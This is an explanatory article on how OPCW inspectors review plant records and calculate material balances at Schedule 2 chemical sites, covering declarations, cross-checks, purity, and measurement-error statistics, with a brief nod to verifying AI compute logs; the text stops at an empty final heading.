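# Records Review and Material-Balance Checks in Schedule 2 Chemical Inspections, and Their Counterpart in AI Compute Logs

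## What a Schedule 2 inspection has to establish

In the records review of a chemical weapons inspection, inspectors compare a plant's production, stock and shipping records with its government's declarations and check whether the quantities add up. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 from The Hague. Inspectors verifying an agreement to limit AI development would have a similar task, with logs of computing use in place of batch sheets and invoices.

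### The ban, and why the plants stay open

OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which entered into force in April 1997, binds each member state under Article I never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any it owns. A toxic chemical, or a precursor (a reactant used to make one), counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and its "types and quantities" fit that purpose. The same liquid can therefore be ordinary stock at one factory and a weapon at another. The condition on quantities makes book-keeping relevant to arms control, because a firm holding forty tonnes of a precursor when its customers take ten would need to explain the excess.

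The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, or Schedules, for inspection purposes. Schedule 1 holds warfare agents such as sarin and mustard gas, along with their closest precursors, all of which have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 3 holds chemicals such as phosgene that industry may make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 2 falls between the two and holds chemicals that pose a significant risk to the treaty's purpose and have some legitimate uses, but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Part A of Schedule 2 lists toxic chemicals, and Part B lists precursors.

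Thiodiglycol, in Part B, is a solvent in inks and a precursor of mustard gas. OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) uses it to illustrate how the lists relate to each other. Dimethyl methylphosphonate, also in Part B, is a flame retardant and a nerve-agent precursor. OPCW's *Most Traded Scheduled Chemicals* opens its Schedule 2 list with several phosphorus compounds from the same entry. PFIB, in Part A, is a very poisonous gas and an unwanted by-product of making fluoropolymers, the family of plastics used in non-stick coatings.

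Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives each state the right to make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, which rules out closing every plant that handles them. It also requires the OPCW to avoid undue intrusion and to conduct inspections without hampering economic or technological development. The plants therefore keep running, their governments report on them, and inspectors check the reports.

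### What states declare

The declarations depend on three terms that Article II defines narrowly. Production is the formation of a chemical through a reaction. Processing is a physical operation, such as formulation, extraction or purification, that does not turn the chemical into another one. Consumption is the conversion of the chemical into another one by reaction. A plant that synthesises thiodiglycol produces it, an ink maker that blends it into a mixture processes it, and a plant that reacts it to make another compound consumes it. In a material balance, production adds to the amount of the chemical in existence, consumption reduces it, and processing changes only its form (a tonne of the pure chemical may end up as five tonnes of a dilute product).

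Part VII of the treaty's verification annex contains the detailed rules for Schedule 2. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces them online in its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Each state sends the OPCW two kinds of data. The first is national totals for the previous calendar year, showing how much of each Schedule 2 chemical the country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, with imports and exports broken down by partner country.

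The other kind of declaration describes individual plant sites. A plant site is a whole works under one operational control, and a plant is a largely self-contained building or area within it. For each site, the state reports the location, the main activities of each declared plant, whether that plant is dedicated to the declared chemical or also makes other things, and its production capacity. The state also reports how much of each chemical the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported over the past year, and whether the chemical was for use on site, sale within the country, or direct export. It must submit these figures within 90 days of the year's end. It must also submit a forecast of the coming year's production, processing and consumption 60 days before that year begins, and report any activity it adds afterwards at least five days before the activity starts.

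Part VII does not require declarations to include opening or closing stock, or purchases from domestic suppliers, so a declaration alone cannot show whether a site's quantities add up. Inspectors have to get the missing numbers from the plant.

Two sets of thresholds decide which sites have to declare and which of those the OPCW may routinely inspect:

| Schedule 2 chemicals | Site must declare above | Site is open to inspection above |
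| --- | --- | --- |
| BZ, an incapacitating agent (marked with an asterisk in Part A) | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| The rest of Part A: PFIB and the Amiton family | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Part B precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |

A site crosses a threshold if at least one of its plants produced, processed or consumed more than that amount of a listed chemical in any of the previous three calendar years, or expects to do so in the next. The rules generally exclude mixtures with a low concentration of the chemical. *Part 716*, the inspection regulation of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), notes that the inspection threshold is always ten times the declaration threshold. A plant site that makes five tonnes of thiodiglycol a year therefore must declare it, but routine inspectors will not check the declaration against the site's books.

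### Three aims, and what records can do for each

At the sites above the higher threshold, Part VII gives inspectors three particular aims. They are to verify that:

- no Schedule 1 chemical is present, and especially that the site is not producing one, outside the narrow exceptions the treaty allows;
- the levels of production, processing or consumption are consistent with the declaration;
- nobody is diverting Schedule 2 chemicals to prohibited activities.

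In FAS's copy, the annex also gives inspectors access to records to provide assurance that there has been no diversion and that production has been consistent with declarations. It provides for sampling and analysis to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals.

Checking consistency with the declaration is the aim that depends most on records, because only records made at the time can show last year's output. Checking for diversion requires both records and physical inspection. A material balance tests whether opening stock plus everything that came in equals everything that went out plus closing stock, so it can reveal that material is missing. But inspectors still have to look at the tanks to confirm that the closing stock exists, and follow the pipes to check that they lead where the process diagram shows.

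Records are weak evidence that a site has no Schedule 1 chemicals, because a firm secretly making a nerve agent would be very unlikely to include it in its own list of chemicals. Records still have a role in checking for these chemicals. OPCW's *Schedule 2 PIB Guidelines*, which advises plants on the briefing that opens an inspection, includes a complete list of the chemicals handled on site and analyses of waste and emissions among the relevant records.

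Inspectors therefore look for physical signs. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for British firms, tells them to expect questions about corrosion-resistant reactors, vapour detectors, ventilation filters, high-security fencing and the medicines in the first-aid room. These questions are probably asked because anyone producing a warfare agent needs unusual equipment and unusual protection for staff. Chemical analysis could establish more, but the guide says inspectors take samples only occasionally, mostly at Schedule 2 sites. On an ordinary visit, the finding on Schedule 1 therefore rests largely on what inspectors see, with documents as supporting evidence.

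### The people on site and the order of events

According to the UK government, the inspection team usually has two to four members, and up to six when it takes samples. The inspectors are full-time OPCW staff, and the state they visit has accepted each of them beforehand.

The escort team accompanies the inspectors on behalf of the inspected state. Every member state must have a national authority, a government office that deals with the OPCW, and the escorts normally come from it or from a department working with it. In Britain the team is usually two officials from the energy ministry and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. In the United States, the Department of Commerce leads the team, which BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* calls the Host Team. Singapore Customs describes its officers as intermediaries between the inspectors and the facility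 who protect the firm's confidential information and see that the country meets its obligations. This dual role affects which records the inspectors get to see.

The plant's staff brief the inspectors, show them round, produce the documents and normally take any samples while the inspectors watch. Inspectors are not allowed to operate the plant's equipment.

The OPCW must give the state at least 48 hours' notice before the team reaches a Schedule 2 site. The team arrives at a designated airport, where British escorts check its mandate, passports and equipment. The state then has 12 hours to get the team to the plant. Plant staff first give a briefing of up to three hours on the layout, safety rules, processes and declared figures. The inspectors then discuss a plan with the escorts and plant staff, may take a general tour, and inspect the declared plant in detail.

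Both the BIS handbook and the British guide place the records review after the physical inspection, although inspectors may also ask for documents as they walk round. Inspectors who have just seen the reactors and storage tanks know roughly what the batch sheets should describe, but they start reading with part of the inspection time already used. The OPCW guidelines exclude the records from the opening briefing but strongly recommend that plants have them ready when the inspection begins.

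An inspection may last no more than 96 hours, not counting the briefings, unless the inspected state agrees to an extension. According to the British guide, inspectors could ask to work around the clock, but in practice they try to keep to the site's normal hours. Four eight-hour days would give them 32 hours for both the plant and the paperwork. Within 24 hours of finishing, they review their written preliminary findings with the escorts and the plant's managers.

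Visits are also infrequent. The treaty allows at most two routine inspections of a site per calendar year, and British Schedule 2 sites have received one every three to four years on average. A single review may therefore have to cover several years of production.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can fail on what nuclear inspectors call correctness (whether what the state declared is true) or completeness (whether it left anything out).

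Suppose a site declares that it produced 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol last year. If the batch sheets add up to 46 tonnes, the declaration is incorrect, and inspectors can find the error by summing the sheets. If the sheets add up to exactly 40 tonnes but a second building on the site made another 12 that nobody reported, the declared plant's figure is correct but the declaration is incomplete. Comparing the declared plant's batch sheets with the declaration will never expose the omission, because both leave out the 12 tonnes. Inspectors need other evidence, such as deliveries of raw material too large for 40 tonnes of product, or a warm reactor in a building left out of the briefing.

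Inspectors do find declarations that are incorrect or incomplete. The UK government guide's examples of problems that call for follow-up include considerably inaccurate production levels, which make a declaration incorrect. They also include undeclared plants doing declarable work and undeclared work with other scheduled chemicals, which make it incomplete.

Routine inspections are better at finding the first fault than the second. They focus on the declared plant, and inspectors must ask for access to other parts of the site. Routine inspections don't cover a factory that was never declared. For that case the treaty provides the challenge inspection. One member state can request it anywhere on another's territory, with only 12 hours' notice. According to the British guide, no state has ever requested one.

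## Which plant records inspectors read and how they cross-check them

The production figure in a declaration starts with an operator writing down what came out of a reactor. A clerk or a computer adds up the month, someone in an office adds up the year, and the national authority sends the total to The Hague. In the records review, inspectors trace the figure back through these steps. They read summaries compiled later and source records made at the time of the event, such as batch sheets, delivery notes and invoices. They compare the quantities in the summaries with the declaration, and the source records help them judge whether the summaries are reliable.

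### The records and their purposes

The OPCW publishes a list, which it calls non-exhaustive, of the records its inspectors generally request at Schedule 2 plants. It gives a purpose for each:

| Record | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Annual and monthly summaries of production, processing, consumption, imports and exports | Verify the declared level of activity; check for diversion |
| Batch records, daily inventory data, on-screen data | Cross-check the integrity of the recording system |
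| Description of the recording system | Confirm how the plant captures and registers data |
| Explanation of any discrepancy | Identify the cause, such as calibration or destruction of some of the chemical |
| Certificates of analysis | Establish the purity of the Schedule 2 chemical |
| Safety data sheets and basic chemistry | Identify a chemical's structure or a mixture's composition |
| Complete list of chemicals on site | Check for Schedule 1 chemicals and for undeclared scheduled chemicals and activities |
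| Analyses of waste and emissions | Check for diversion and for any scheduled chemical |
| Business registration and certificates | Verify the site's name, owner and address |

A batch sheet is probably the closest thing a plant has to a direct record of production, but the OPCW lists it as a way to test the recording system and relies on the summaries for the declared level. Financial auditors similarly test a selection of transactions to decide how far they can trust a ledger. This approach saves a lot of time, but the year's total then depends partly on entries that the inspectors have not traced.

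A certificate of analysis is a laboratory's statement of what a batch or delivery contains. Inspectors need it because the weights a plant records include impurities. For example, a tank with 10 tonnes of liquid at 95% purity holds 9.5 tonnes of the declared chemical. Inspectors can use waste analyses to check claimed losses. If a firm says two missing tonnes went out with the effluent, its effluent analyses for those months should show roughly that amount of the chemical.

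The UK government's list for Schedule 2 sites overlaps with this one and adds sales records, invoices, credit notes, dispatch records, and records of raw materials bought and used. It also includes downtime and maintenance records, operating procedures, and diagrams of the process and its pipework. Many of these records are useful because people made them for reasons unrelated to the treaty. An accounts clerk raises an invoice so that the firm gets paid, and a warehouse worker fills in a dispatch record to show that a load has left.

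Inspectors need credit notes to read the invoices correctly. A firm that invoices 10 tonnes and credits the customer for 2 returned tonnes has sold 8, and the returned 2 tonnes should be back in stock. Inspectors use downtime records to check the dates on batch sheets. If maintenance staff had the reactor open for the second half of March, a batch sheet dated 20 March needs explaining. So does a week with neither batch sheets nor recorded downtime for the reactor, because the plant may have been making something else.

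Raw material records can expose production that the batch sheets omit. Suppose a recipe uses 0.8 tonnes of the main raw material per tonne of product. A declared output of 40 tonnes would need 32 tonnes of raw material. A site that used 41.6 tonnes had enough to make 52 tonnes of product, and the 12-tonne difference would match the undeclared output from the second building in the earlier example. Poor yields could also explain the extra raw material, so the inspectors would ask about yields before concluding anything.

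NACWC's *Verification*, a guide from India's national authority, describes much the same exercise. India had received 100 Schedule 2 inspections by June 2024. The guide bases the material balance on records of products, intermediates, consumption, processing, sales and purchases, and it limits the check to products the inspection covers. This limit protects the firm's other business but makes it harder for inspectors to notice raw material going into an undeclared process.

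### Why inspectors ask how the recording system works

An inspector reading "1.25 tonnes" on a batch sheet needs to know where the number came from. It could be from a scale under the drums, a flow meter on the outlet pipe, a level gauge on the receiving tank, or the recipe's expected yield, copied out of habit. The three instruments have different measurement errors, and the expected yield is not a measurement. The inspector also needs to know whether the plant records a batch when it leaves the reactor or when the laboratory approves it, whether reworked material counts twice, and who can change an entry afterwards.

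The UK government tells firms that inspectors will expect them to explain and demonstrate how they complete their declarations, and will then work out how accurate the figures are. OPCW's *Revised Templates for Preliminary Findings and Final Inspection Reports* (2016) follows the same order in its instructions for the records part, which begin with a description of the plant's material accounting system and then cover the inspectors' cross-checking.

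Many business software systems can deduct raw materials from stock automatically. When an operator reports a finished batch, the software subtracts the quantities in the standard recipe, whatever the operator actually used. Accountants call this backflushing. Recorded output and recorded raw material use will then agree even if the real process wastes a tenth of its feed, because the software calculated one figure from the other. An inspector would learn nothing from comparing the two figures, and the discrepancy would come to light only when someone counted the stock.

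The OPCW's list of acronyms for Schedule 2 reports includes three kinds of computer system that inspectors may encounter. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, such as SAP, handles orders, stock and accounts. A distributed control system runs a whole process from a control room. A programmable logic controller is a small industrial computer that typically runs one machine or one step.

ERP records and control-system records are good evidence of different things. An ERP entry names the chemical, the customer and the date, and it links to invoices that accountants and tax officials may also examine. But staff type or scan in many entries, perhaps hours after the event, and authorised staff can post corrections. A control system stores temperatures, flows, tank levels and weights as its instruments measure them. Those readings are good evidence of when a reactor ran and for how long.

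Control-room histories are weaker evidence of what the reactor made. On a multipurpose plant, several products might have similar heating curves, and the name attached to a run may only be the recipe an operator selected. Inspectors therefore learn most by comparing these histories with the ERP records. If the ERP system lists a batch of thiodiglycol on 12 March, the control-room history for that day should show a reactor filling, heating and emptying about 1.25 tonnes into the right tank. A reactor run with no matching ERP batch would be more worrying than a small difference in weight.

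### Following one figure to its sources

The OPCW and national guides don't lay out a step-by-step tracing procedure, but the records they list suggest an obvious one. Suppose the site that declares 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol for last year made it in 32 batches of about 1.25 tonnes.

The plant's annual summary should show the same 40 tonnes as the declaration. If it shows 42, the cause may be mundane. Someone may have copied a draft, the firm may have corrected its summary after submitting the declaration, or the summary may give the weight of the product while the declaration gives only the weight of the thiodiglycol in it (42.1 tonnes at 95% purity contain 40). If 42 tonnes is the right figure, the declaration is incorrect, but the plant's books may still be sound.

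Inspectors compare the annual summary with the twelve monthly summaries, which should add up to the same total. If they don't, a month may be missing, or the firm may have been inconsistent about where the year ends. A batch that started on 30 December and finished on 2 January can be counted in either year, in both or in neither. Inspectors can find out which by checking the neighbouring year's records.

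Inspectors compare the monthly summary with the batch sheets. If the March summary shows 3.75 tonnes and the file holds three sheets for 1.24, 1.27 and 1.24 tonnes, the records agree. A fourth sheet would suggest that the plant made more than it reported, unless one batch failed and was reworked. If there are only two sheets, either one is lost or the third batch never existed. Overstated production could account on paper for raw material that went somewhere else. Inspectors can also check for gaps in the batch numbers. If the sheets run 107, 108, 110, plant staff should be able to explain what happened to 109.

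Inspectors can compare batch sheets with tickets from the weighbridge, a scale that weighs whole lorries, to check what left the site. Neither the OPCW's list nor the British one names these tickets, though they would fit under dispatch records. Batches rarely match lorries one for one, because several batches may share a storage tank, so the inspector has to use the stock record to link them. If a lorry weighs 14 tonnes empty and 16.5 tonnes loaded, the recorded stock should fall by 2.5 tonnes minus the weight of the drums. A smaller fall means the lorry also carried something else, or the stock record is wrong. If stock falls and there is no ticket, the material may have gone into another process on site, which should then have its own consumption record.

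Inspectors check each weighbridge ticket against an invoice, which should charge a named customer for the same load. A load without an invoice could be a free sample, a transfer to another of the firm's sites, or waste on its way to an incinerator, each of which should have its own paperwork. If there is none, mustard-gas precursor has left for an unknown destination, and the inspectors have a possible diversion to resolve. If there is an invoice but no load, the customer may not have collected the purchase yet, in which case the drums should still be in the warehouse.

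This route mostly tests correctness. To test completeness, inspectors have to go the other way and look in the summary for a source record, such as a drum label, a raw material delivery record or a production log entry.

BIS lists production logs among the items inspectors may examine during the physical inspection, before the main records review begins. So an inspector who notes three batch numbers in the control room on the first morning can look for them in the monthly summaries two days later.

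### Which batches to trace

None of the OPCW, British, American or Indian guidance explains how inspectors choose which batches to trace. The choice would hardly matter at the example plant, because three years of production comes to 96 batch sheets and an inspector could probably read them all within a day.

At a busier plant, it matters a great deal how many batch sheets are read and who picks them. Suppose a plant has 1,000 batch sheets for the period and ten are wrong in a way an inspector would notice on reading them. If the inspectors pick 50 sheets at random, they have about a 40% chance of getting at least one of the ten. With 250 sheets, the chance is about 94%. These odds assume that the inspectors choose the sheets. A folder of typical batches chosen by the plant's staff may reveal very little about the rest.

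At Schedule 1 facilities, the OPCW requires inspectors who check only some of the containers in a store to record that their inventory was partial or a spot check, and to state the criteria they used to select the containers. The records part of the Schedule 2 form has no equivalent requirement. The UK government mentions a technique called random selective access, in which inspectors pick out a filing cabinet or a set of documents, but presents it as a way to protect confidential papers.

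### How far back the review goes

For Schedule 2 sites, the UK government says inspectors verify the declarations for the three previous calendar years and look at records up to the date of the inspection. They can go further back if the parties agree. The OPCW's report form covers the same three years and the current year to date. The state has declared only a forecast for the current year, so inspectors can check what the plant has done so far but have no final figure to compare it with.

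The three-year review period is close to the average interval between British inspections, so most production should be reviewed at some point, but gaps are possible. Suppose one team visits in June 2022 and reads records up to that month. If the next team comes in 2026, its review period starts in January 2023, so neither team will have reviewed the second half of 2022 unless the later one obtains agreement to go further back. A visit in 2025 would leave no gap, because the review period would start in January 2022.

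The British list also covers a shorter period for some of the records most useful for cross-checks. Sites should have three years of production, import and export records ready, but raw material, dispatch and downtime records only for the last calendar year. Elsewhere the same guide says inspectors need to see all relevant records used for the declarations, including delivery notes and stock takes, so they can presumably ask for older ones. A firm that had prepared only the listed records would then have to find the others during the inspection, when time is limited.

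The American rule, BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* (Part 716), instead requires a facility to give inspectors access to all the supporting material it used to prepare its declarations. This must include records of activity since the start of the previous calendar year, even if the firm has not yet filed its declaration for that year, so an inspection in February can cover last year's production. That period appears to be a minimum, since the supporting material for earlier declarations is open as well.

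Part 716 also covers all records of the movement into, around and from the facility of declared chemicals, their feedstock (the raw materials for them) and any products formed from them. This helps inspectors check that a declaration is complete, because the duty does not depend on which records the firm used to prepare it. A firm that left a building out of its declaration would probably have left that building's batch sheets out of its supporting material too, but the delivery notes for raw material sent there would still be movement records.

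The British guide and the BIS handbook both define a plant to include the same movement records, along with its storage areas and laboratory. The idea is therefore not unique to the United States, but Part 716 makes it an explicit duty for the firm.

### How long firms must keep the records

Section 721.2 of the BIS chemical weapons regulations requires firms in the United States to keep supporting material for five years from the date the declaration was due or the date they submitted it. A batch sheet from January 2025 supports a declaration due in early 2026, so the firm has to keep it until early 2031, about six years after the operator filled it in. An inspection that goes back three calendar years would need that sheet no later than December 2028, more than two years before the firm could discard it.

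Section 721.1, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), also requires the firm to let BIS or another competent agency copy any record that concerns compliance, and to provide the equipment and, if necessary, the staff to find and read it. This could matter for old production data that the firm's current software can no longer open. For the inspection, BIS accepts paper, microfilm, microfiche or remote access by computer, and the Host Team passes the records to the inspectors.

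Older records can be hard to get in time if a plant has been sold. If the previous owner kept them, Part 716 requires that owner to make them available, and the current owner must tell BIS who holds them on receiving notice of an inspection. BIS may then have only about two days to locate the other company's archive and retrieve the relevant files.

In Britain, section 22 of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires firms to keep adequate records, and firms that don't can be prosecuted. The UK government's guide sets no retention period, but in practice a Schedule 2 site would need records for at least the three past years that inspectors review, plus the current year.

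### What the inspectors write down

The OPCW's report form for Schedule 2 inspections has a part called "Review of relevant records". Inspectors describe the accounting system, then write down what they did, such as cross-checking, and list the items they reviewed and returned. A table gives the name of each record, its period or date, and the purpose of reading it. The next part of the form lists the declared quantities next to the verified ones and gives the figures for the material balance.

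The 2016 Schedule 2 form asks for less detail about records than some of the OPCW's other forms do. It does not ask inspectors to describe the quality of their access to records, as they must at Schedule 1 facilities. It also lacks the fourth column found in the form for ordinary chemical plants, which the UK government reprints, for noting whether a document stayed on site in a jointly sealed container or left with the team.

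British escorts also check that the inspectors' hard drives are blank and that no documents leave without the site's full consent. The next team can learn from the report which kinds of record earlier inspectors read and which totals they verified, but it will therefore usually have to ask the plant again for the batch sheets behind those totals.

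## How the material balance is calculated and how large its error is

Once inspectors have stock, production and shipment figures that they trust, they can calculate how much of the Schedule 2 chemical the plant should have left and compare the result with the tanks. OPCW's *Schedule 2 mass balance guidance* has them work out the closing stock from the other quantities. With the entries in the organisation's report form, the sum is:

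> closing stock = opening stock + domestic purchases + imports + production − consumption − domestic transfers − exports

Domestic transfers are deliveries to customers or other sites in the same country. The calculated stock is called the book stock. Plant staff then measure the actual stock, sometimes with the inspectors watching, and any difference between the two figures needs an explanation.

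### The OPCW's table

The OPCW's 2016 form for Schedule 2 inspections has one table of quantities for each chemical, with declared and verified columns for each period under review. The last column below shows one year at an invented thiodiglycol plant, the example used in the rest of this section.

| Row in the OPCW's table | Declared figure? | Effect on the balance | Invented plant (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
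| Opening stock | No | Starting point | 12 |
| Purchase (domestic) | No | Adds | 0 |
| Import | Yes | Adds | 0 |
| Production | Yes | Adds | 240 |
| Consumption | Yes | Subtracts | 150 |
| Processing | Yes | Usually none | 0 |
| Transfers (domestic) | No | Subtracts | 55 |
| Export | Yes | Subtracts | 30 |
| Closing stock | No | Result | 17 |
| Physical inventory | Measured on site | Compared with the result | 16.2 |

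The form has "n.a." in the declared column for opening and closing stocks, domestic purchases and domestic transfers. An analyst in The Hague who has only the declaration sees 240 tonnes produced, 150 consumed and 30 exported, which leaves 60 tonnes. The plant could have sold all 60 to domestic customers, stored them or lost them. The declaration lists the kinds of product that domestic customers make from the chemical, but not the quantity sold to them. Inspectors can learn only at the site that 55 tonnes went to domestic customers and that the stock rose by 5.

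States declare more about Schedule 1 chemicals than about Schedule 2 chemicals. The declaration form for Schedule 1 facilities includes the quantities received and supplied and the year-end stock, so an analyst could calculate much of the material balance before inspectors travel.

The physical inventory is the only entry that inspectors can see for themselves, and only on the day they visit. Figures for older stocks come from the plant's past stocktakes. Inspectors who visit in June can start from the opening stock three years back, add and subtract every recorded change up to June, and compare the result with what is in the tank. They should also check that each year's opening stock equals the previous year's closing stock. If the books close on 31 December with 17 tonnes and open on 1 January with 16.2, each year can balance even though 0.8 tonnes are unaccounted for.

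The OPCW recommends that plants calculate the balance before an inspection so that they can find problems and prepare explanations. This probably saves a good deal of inspection time, but the first balance inspectors see may then be the plant's own, so they need to recalculate at least part of it from the source records.

### Purity and rounding

All quantities must refer to the chemical itself. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), a non-binding guide that the organisation revised in 2022, tells states to leave out packaging and count only the chemical contained in a product. In its example, a site that consumes 12 tonnes of a 65% solution declares 7.80 tonnes. The table in the report form has "100%" above the columns for past years, which appears to mean the same thing.

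Mistakes over purity can easily be larger than measurement errors. If the invented plant's product is 95% pure, the product containing its 240 tonnes of thiodiglycol weighs 252.6 tonnes. A clerk who records production as the full weight and shipments as the weight of the thiodiglycol alone will create a difference of 12.6 tonnes, even if no material is missing.

States round declared quantities to three significant figures, so 1,234 tonnes becomes 1,230. For a plant making a few thousand tonnes a year, rounding alone can put the declared figure off by up to 5 tonnes, which is five times the amount at which a site must declare a Part B precursor such as thiodiglycol. This affects the comparison between the declared and verified figures, but it need not affect the balance, which inspectors can calculate from the plant's unrounded records.

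### Processing and dilute mixtures

The material balance normally excludes processing. If a plant buys 20 tonnes of crude thiodiglycol and purifies it, the 20 tonnes are already in the balance as a purchase, so adding them under processing would count them twice. The OPCW treats purification as part of production when it follows production in the same plant, and asks for no separate processing figure. Purification in a separate plant counts as processing. Repackaging doesn't count as processing.

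The exception is diluted material. States do not have to declare mixtures with 30% or less of a Part B precursor, and the OPCW's balance likewise counts stocks, transfers and exports only if the concentration is above 30%. The guidance has a separate line, "Quantity ≤30%", for material that processing has diluted to that level. The 2016 table has no such line, so inspectors presumably account for this material on a worksheet or a later version of the form.

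Suppose a plant blends 10 tonnes of pure thiodiglycol to make 40 tonnes of a 25% mixture. The 10 tonnes still exist, but because the mixture is below the 30% limit, the inspectors enter them on the separate line and stop counting them as stock. If the plant had made 25 tonnes of a 40% mixture instead, the same 10 tonnes would have stayed in the balance until somebody used or sold them. When a plant concentrates a mixture from 30% or less to above 30%, the chemical in it joins the balance.

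This limit spares many firms that handle weak mixtures from paperwork, but inspectors can't use the balance to track the chemical once it is dilute enough. They can check from batch sheets and samples that the plant made a 25% mixture, but the calculation does not show who received it. A separate trade rule covers part of the gap by barring products with more than 10% of a Part B chemical from going to countries outside the treaty, unless they are packaged consumer goods.

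The limits for the toxic chemicals in Part A are much lower. Mixtures containing 1% or less of these chemicals are exempt. If a mixture contains between 1% and 10%, the site is exempt only if the yearly amount is below the inspection threshold.

For some chemicals, the balance is very weak evidence. Many processes make a Schedule 2 chemical in one step and use it up in the next without isolating it. The OPCW counts this as production if the plant could have isolated the chemical. Because nobody measures the chemical between steps, the handbook lets plants declare a calculated amount. A plant might calculate from its final product that it made 80 tonnes of the intermediate and consumed 80 tonnes. Those figures will always balance, because both come from the same calculation. To learn anything, inspectors have to look at the inputs to the first step and the output of the last.

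### Waste and losses

The UK government lists waste sent off site and losses on site among the terms of the balance, but under the OPCW's guidance, inspectors should not add losses or stock adjustments to the calculation. They can describe the plant's procedure for adjusting stock to help justify a difference.

Waste that the plant treats itself may count as consumption. If the plant burns 3 tonnes of spoiled thiodiglycol, the incinerator turns it into other chemicals, and the OPCW requires the site to declare such consumption above the usual threshold of 1 tonne. A tanker of waste going to an outside contractor has a weight and a recipient, so inspectors could reasonably enter its contents as a domestic transfer. A spill that no one weighed is a loss. It is left out of the sum, and the plant cites it to explain why the sum does not balance.

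Keeping losses separate makes sense, because a plant that could enter any amount as a loss could make every balance close. Stock adjustments cause the same problem less obviously. If the invented plant's stocktake finds 16.2 tonnes and the books show 17, an accountant will normally post a correction of minus 0.8, which makes the books match the tank. Inspectors who take their closing stock from the corrected books will find no difference, so they need the figure from before the correction.

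### How accurate the example's balance is

The book stock at the invented plant is 12 + 240 − 150 − 55 − 30 = 17 tonnes, but the tank holds 16.2. Whether the missing 0.8 tonnes is a concern depends on how accurately the plant measures the other quantities in the balance.

The OPCW's report form and the British guide give no measured error rates for chemical plants, so the rates here are assumptions. Suppose the yearly totals for production and consumption each have a standard error of 0.5%, shipments 0.1% and stocks 1%. (A standard error is the typical size of a measurement's error, and about two thirds of results fall within one standard error of the truth.)

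| Term | Tonnes | Standard error | Error in tonnes | Squared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production | 240 | 0.5% | 1.20 | 1.440 |
| Consumption | 150 | 0.5% | 0.75 | 0.563 |
| Measured closing stock | 16.2 | 1% | 0.16 | 0.026 |
| Opening stock | 12 | 1% | 0.12 | 0.014 |
| Domestic transfers | 55 | 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Exports | 30 | 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| Whole balance | | | 1.43 | 2.047 |

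If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is 1.43 tonnes. This is larger than both the missing 0.8 tonnes and the 1-tonne declaration threshold.

The errors on production and consumption account for 98% of the squared total. A better tank gauge would therefore barely reduce the error of the balance, while halving the error on production would cut it to about 1 tonne. The flow through this plant is much larger than its stock, so the balance is a small difference between large numbers, and an error that is trivial relative to 240 tonnes is substantial relative to 17.

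These assumed rates are probably achievable, but a plant could easily do worse. An error of 0.1% on shipments means a weighbridge is right to within 20 kg on a 20-tonne load. The same 20 kg would be 0.8% of a 2.5-tonne load. Tank measurements depend on temperature, since many organic liquids expand by a little under 0.1% per degree. A tank that has warmed by ten degrees can look nearly 1% fuller with nothing added. Some of the chemical will also be in pipes and reactors, where a tank gauge can't measure it.

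### How much could go missing

Even with nothing missing, measurement error would produce an apparent loss of 0.8 tonnes or more at this plant in about 29% of years. The result is therefore weak evidence for or against a diversion.

To use the balance as a test, inspectors would have to decide how large a difference counts as an alarm. Lowering the limit catches more real losses but also causes more false alarms. If they accept a false alarm in 5% of the years when nothing is missing, they should set the limit at 1.645 standard errors, or about 2.35 tonnes, and the 0.8-tonne difference would fall below it.

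A real loss of 2.35 tonnes would then set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to shrink the apparent loss as to enlarge it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger, or about 4.7 tonnes in total. The test would detect a loss of 3 tonnes about two-thirds of the time, and a loss of 1 tonne only about 17% of the time.

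If the percentage errors stay the same, the amount someone would have to take before the test became 95% reliable grows with the size of the plant. It would be 47 tonnes at a plant with ten times the flows and stocks, and about half a tonne at a plant with a tenth of them.

### Balancing several years together

Inspectors can calculate one balance for the whole three-year review period, so that random errors partly cancel from year to year. If flows stay the same over the three years, the standard error of the example's balance grows by a factor of roughly the square root of three, from 1.43 to about 2.5 tonnes. The loss that inspectors can detect with 95% probability grows to about 8 tonnes, or 2.7 tonnes a year. A three-year balance is therefore better than three yearly ones at finding a small, steady diversion, although the diversion may have been going on for three years by the time inspectors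 find it.

This only works if the errors are random. A production meter that always reads 0.5% low will miss about 1.2 tonnes a year, or 3.6 tonnes over three years. The total error from a constant bias like this grows in proportion to time and soon exceeds the random error. A bias can also hide a loss. The unmeasured 1.2 tonnes would normally show up as extra stock in the tank, but if someone removed it each year, the balance would close exactly.

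A bias in the other direction produces a false loss. If the meter reads 0.5% high, the records overstate production by 3.6 tonnes over three years. The three-year alarm limit is about 4 tonnes, so a plant that diverted nothing would come close to triggering the alarm even without random error.

The assumed 0.5% error on production is more likely to be a bias than it first appears. At 1.25 tonnes a batch, the plant makes 192 batches a year. If each batch's weight had its own independent error of 0.5%, the errors would almost cancel, leaving an error of under 0.1 tonnes in the yearly total. A yearly total that is uncertain by 0.5% must therefore contain an error that most of the batches share, such as one from a badly calibrated meter. That error is independent from one year to the next only if someone recalibrates the meter in between.

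Differences of 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9 tonnes in three successive years, all in the same direction, would fit a biased meter and steady theft equally well. Inspectors can't tell the two apart from the balance alone, but they can ask for the meter's calibration certificates or compare its readings with the weighbridge's.

### Explanations instead of a tolerance

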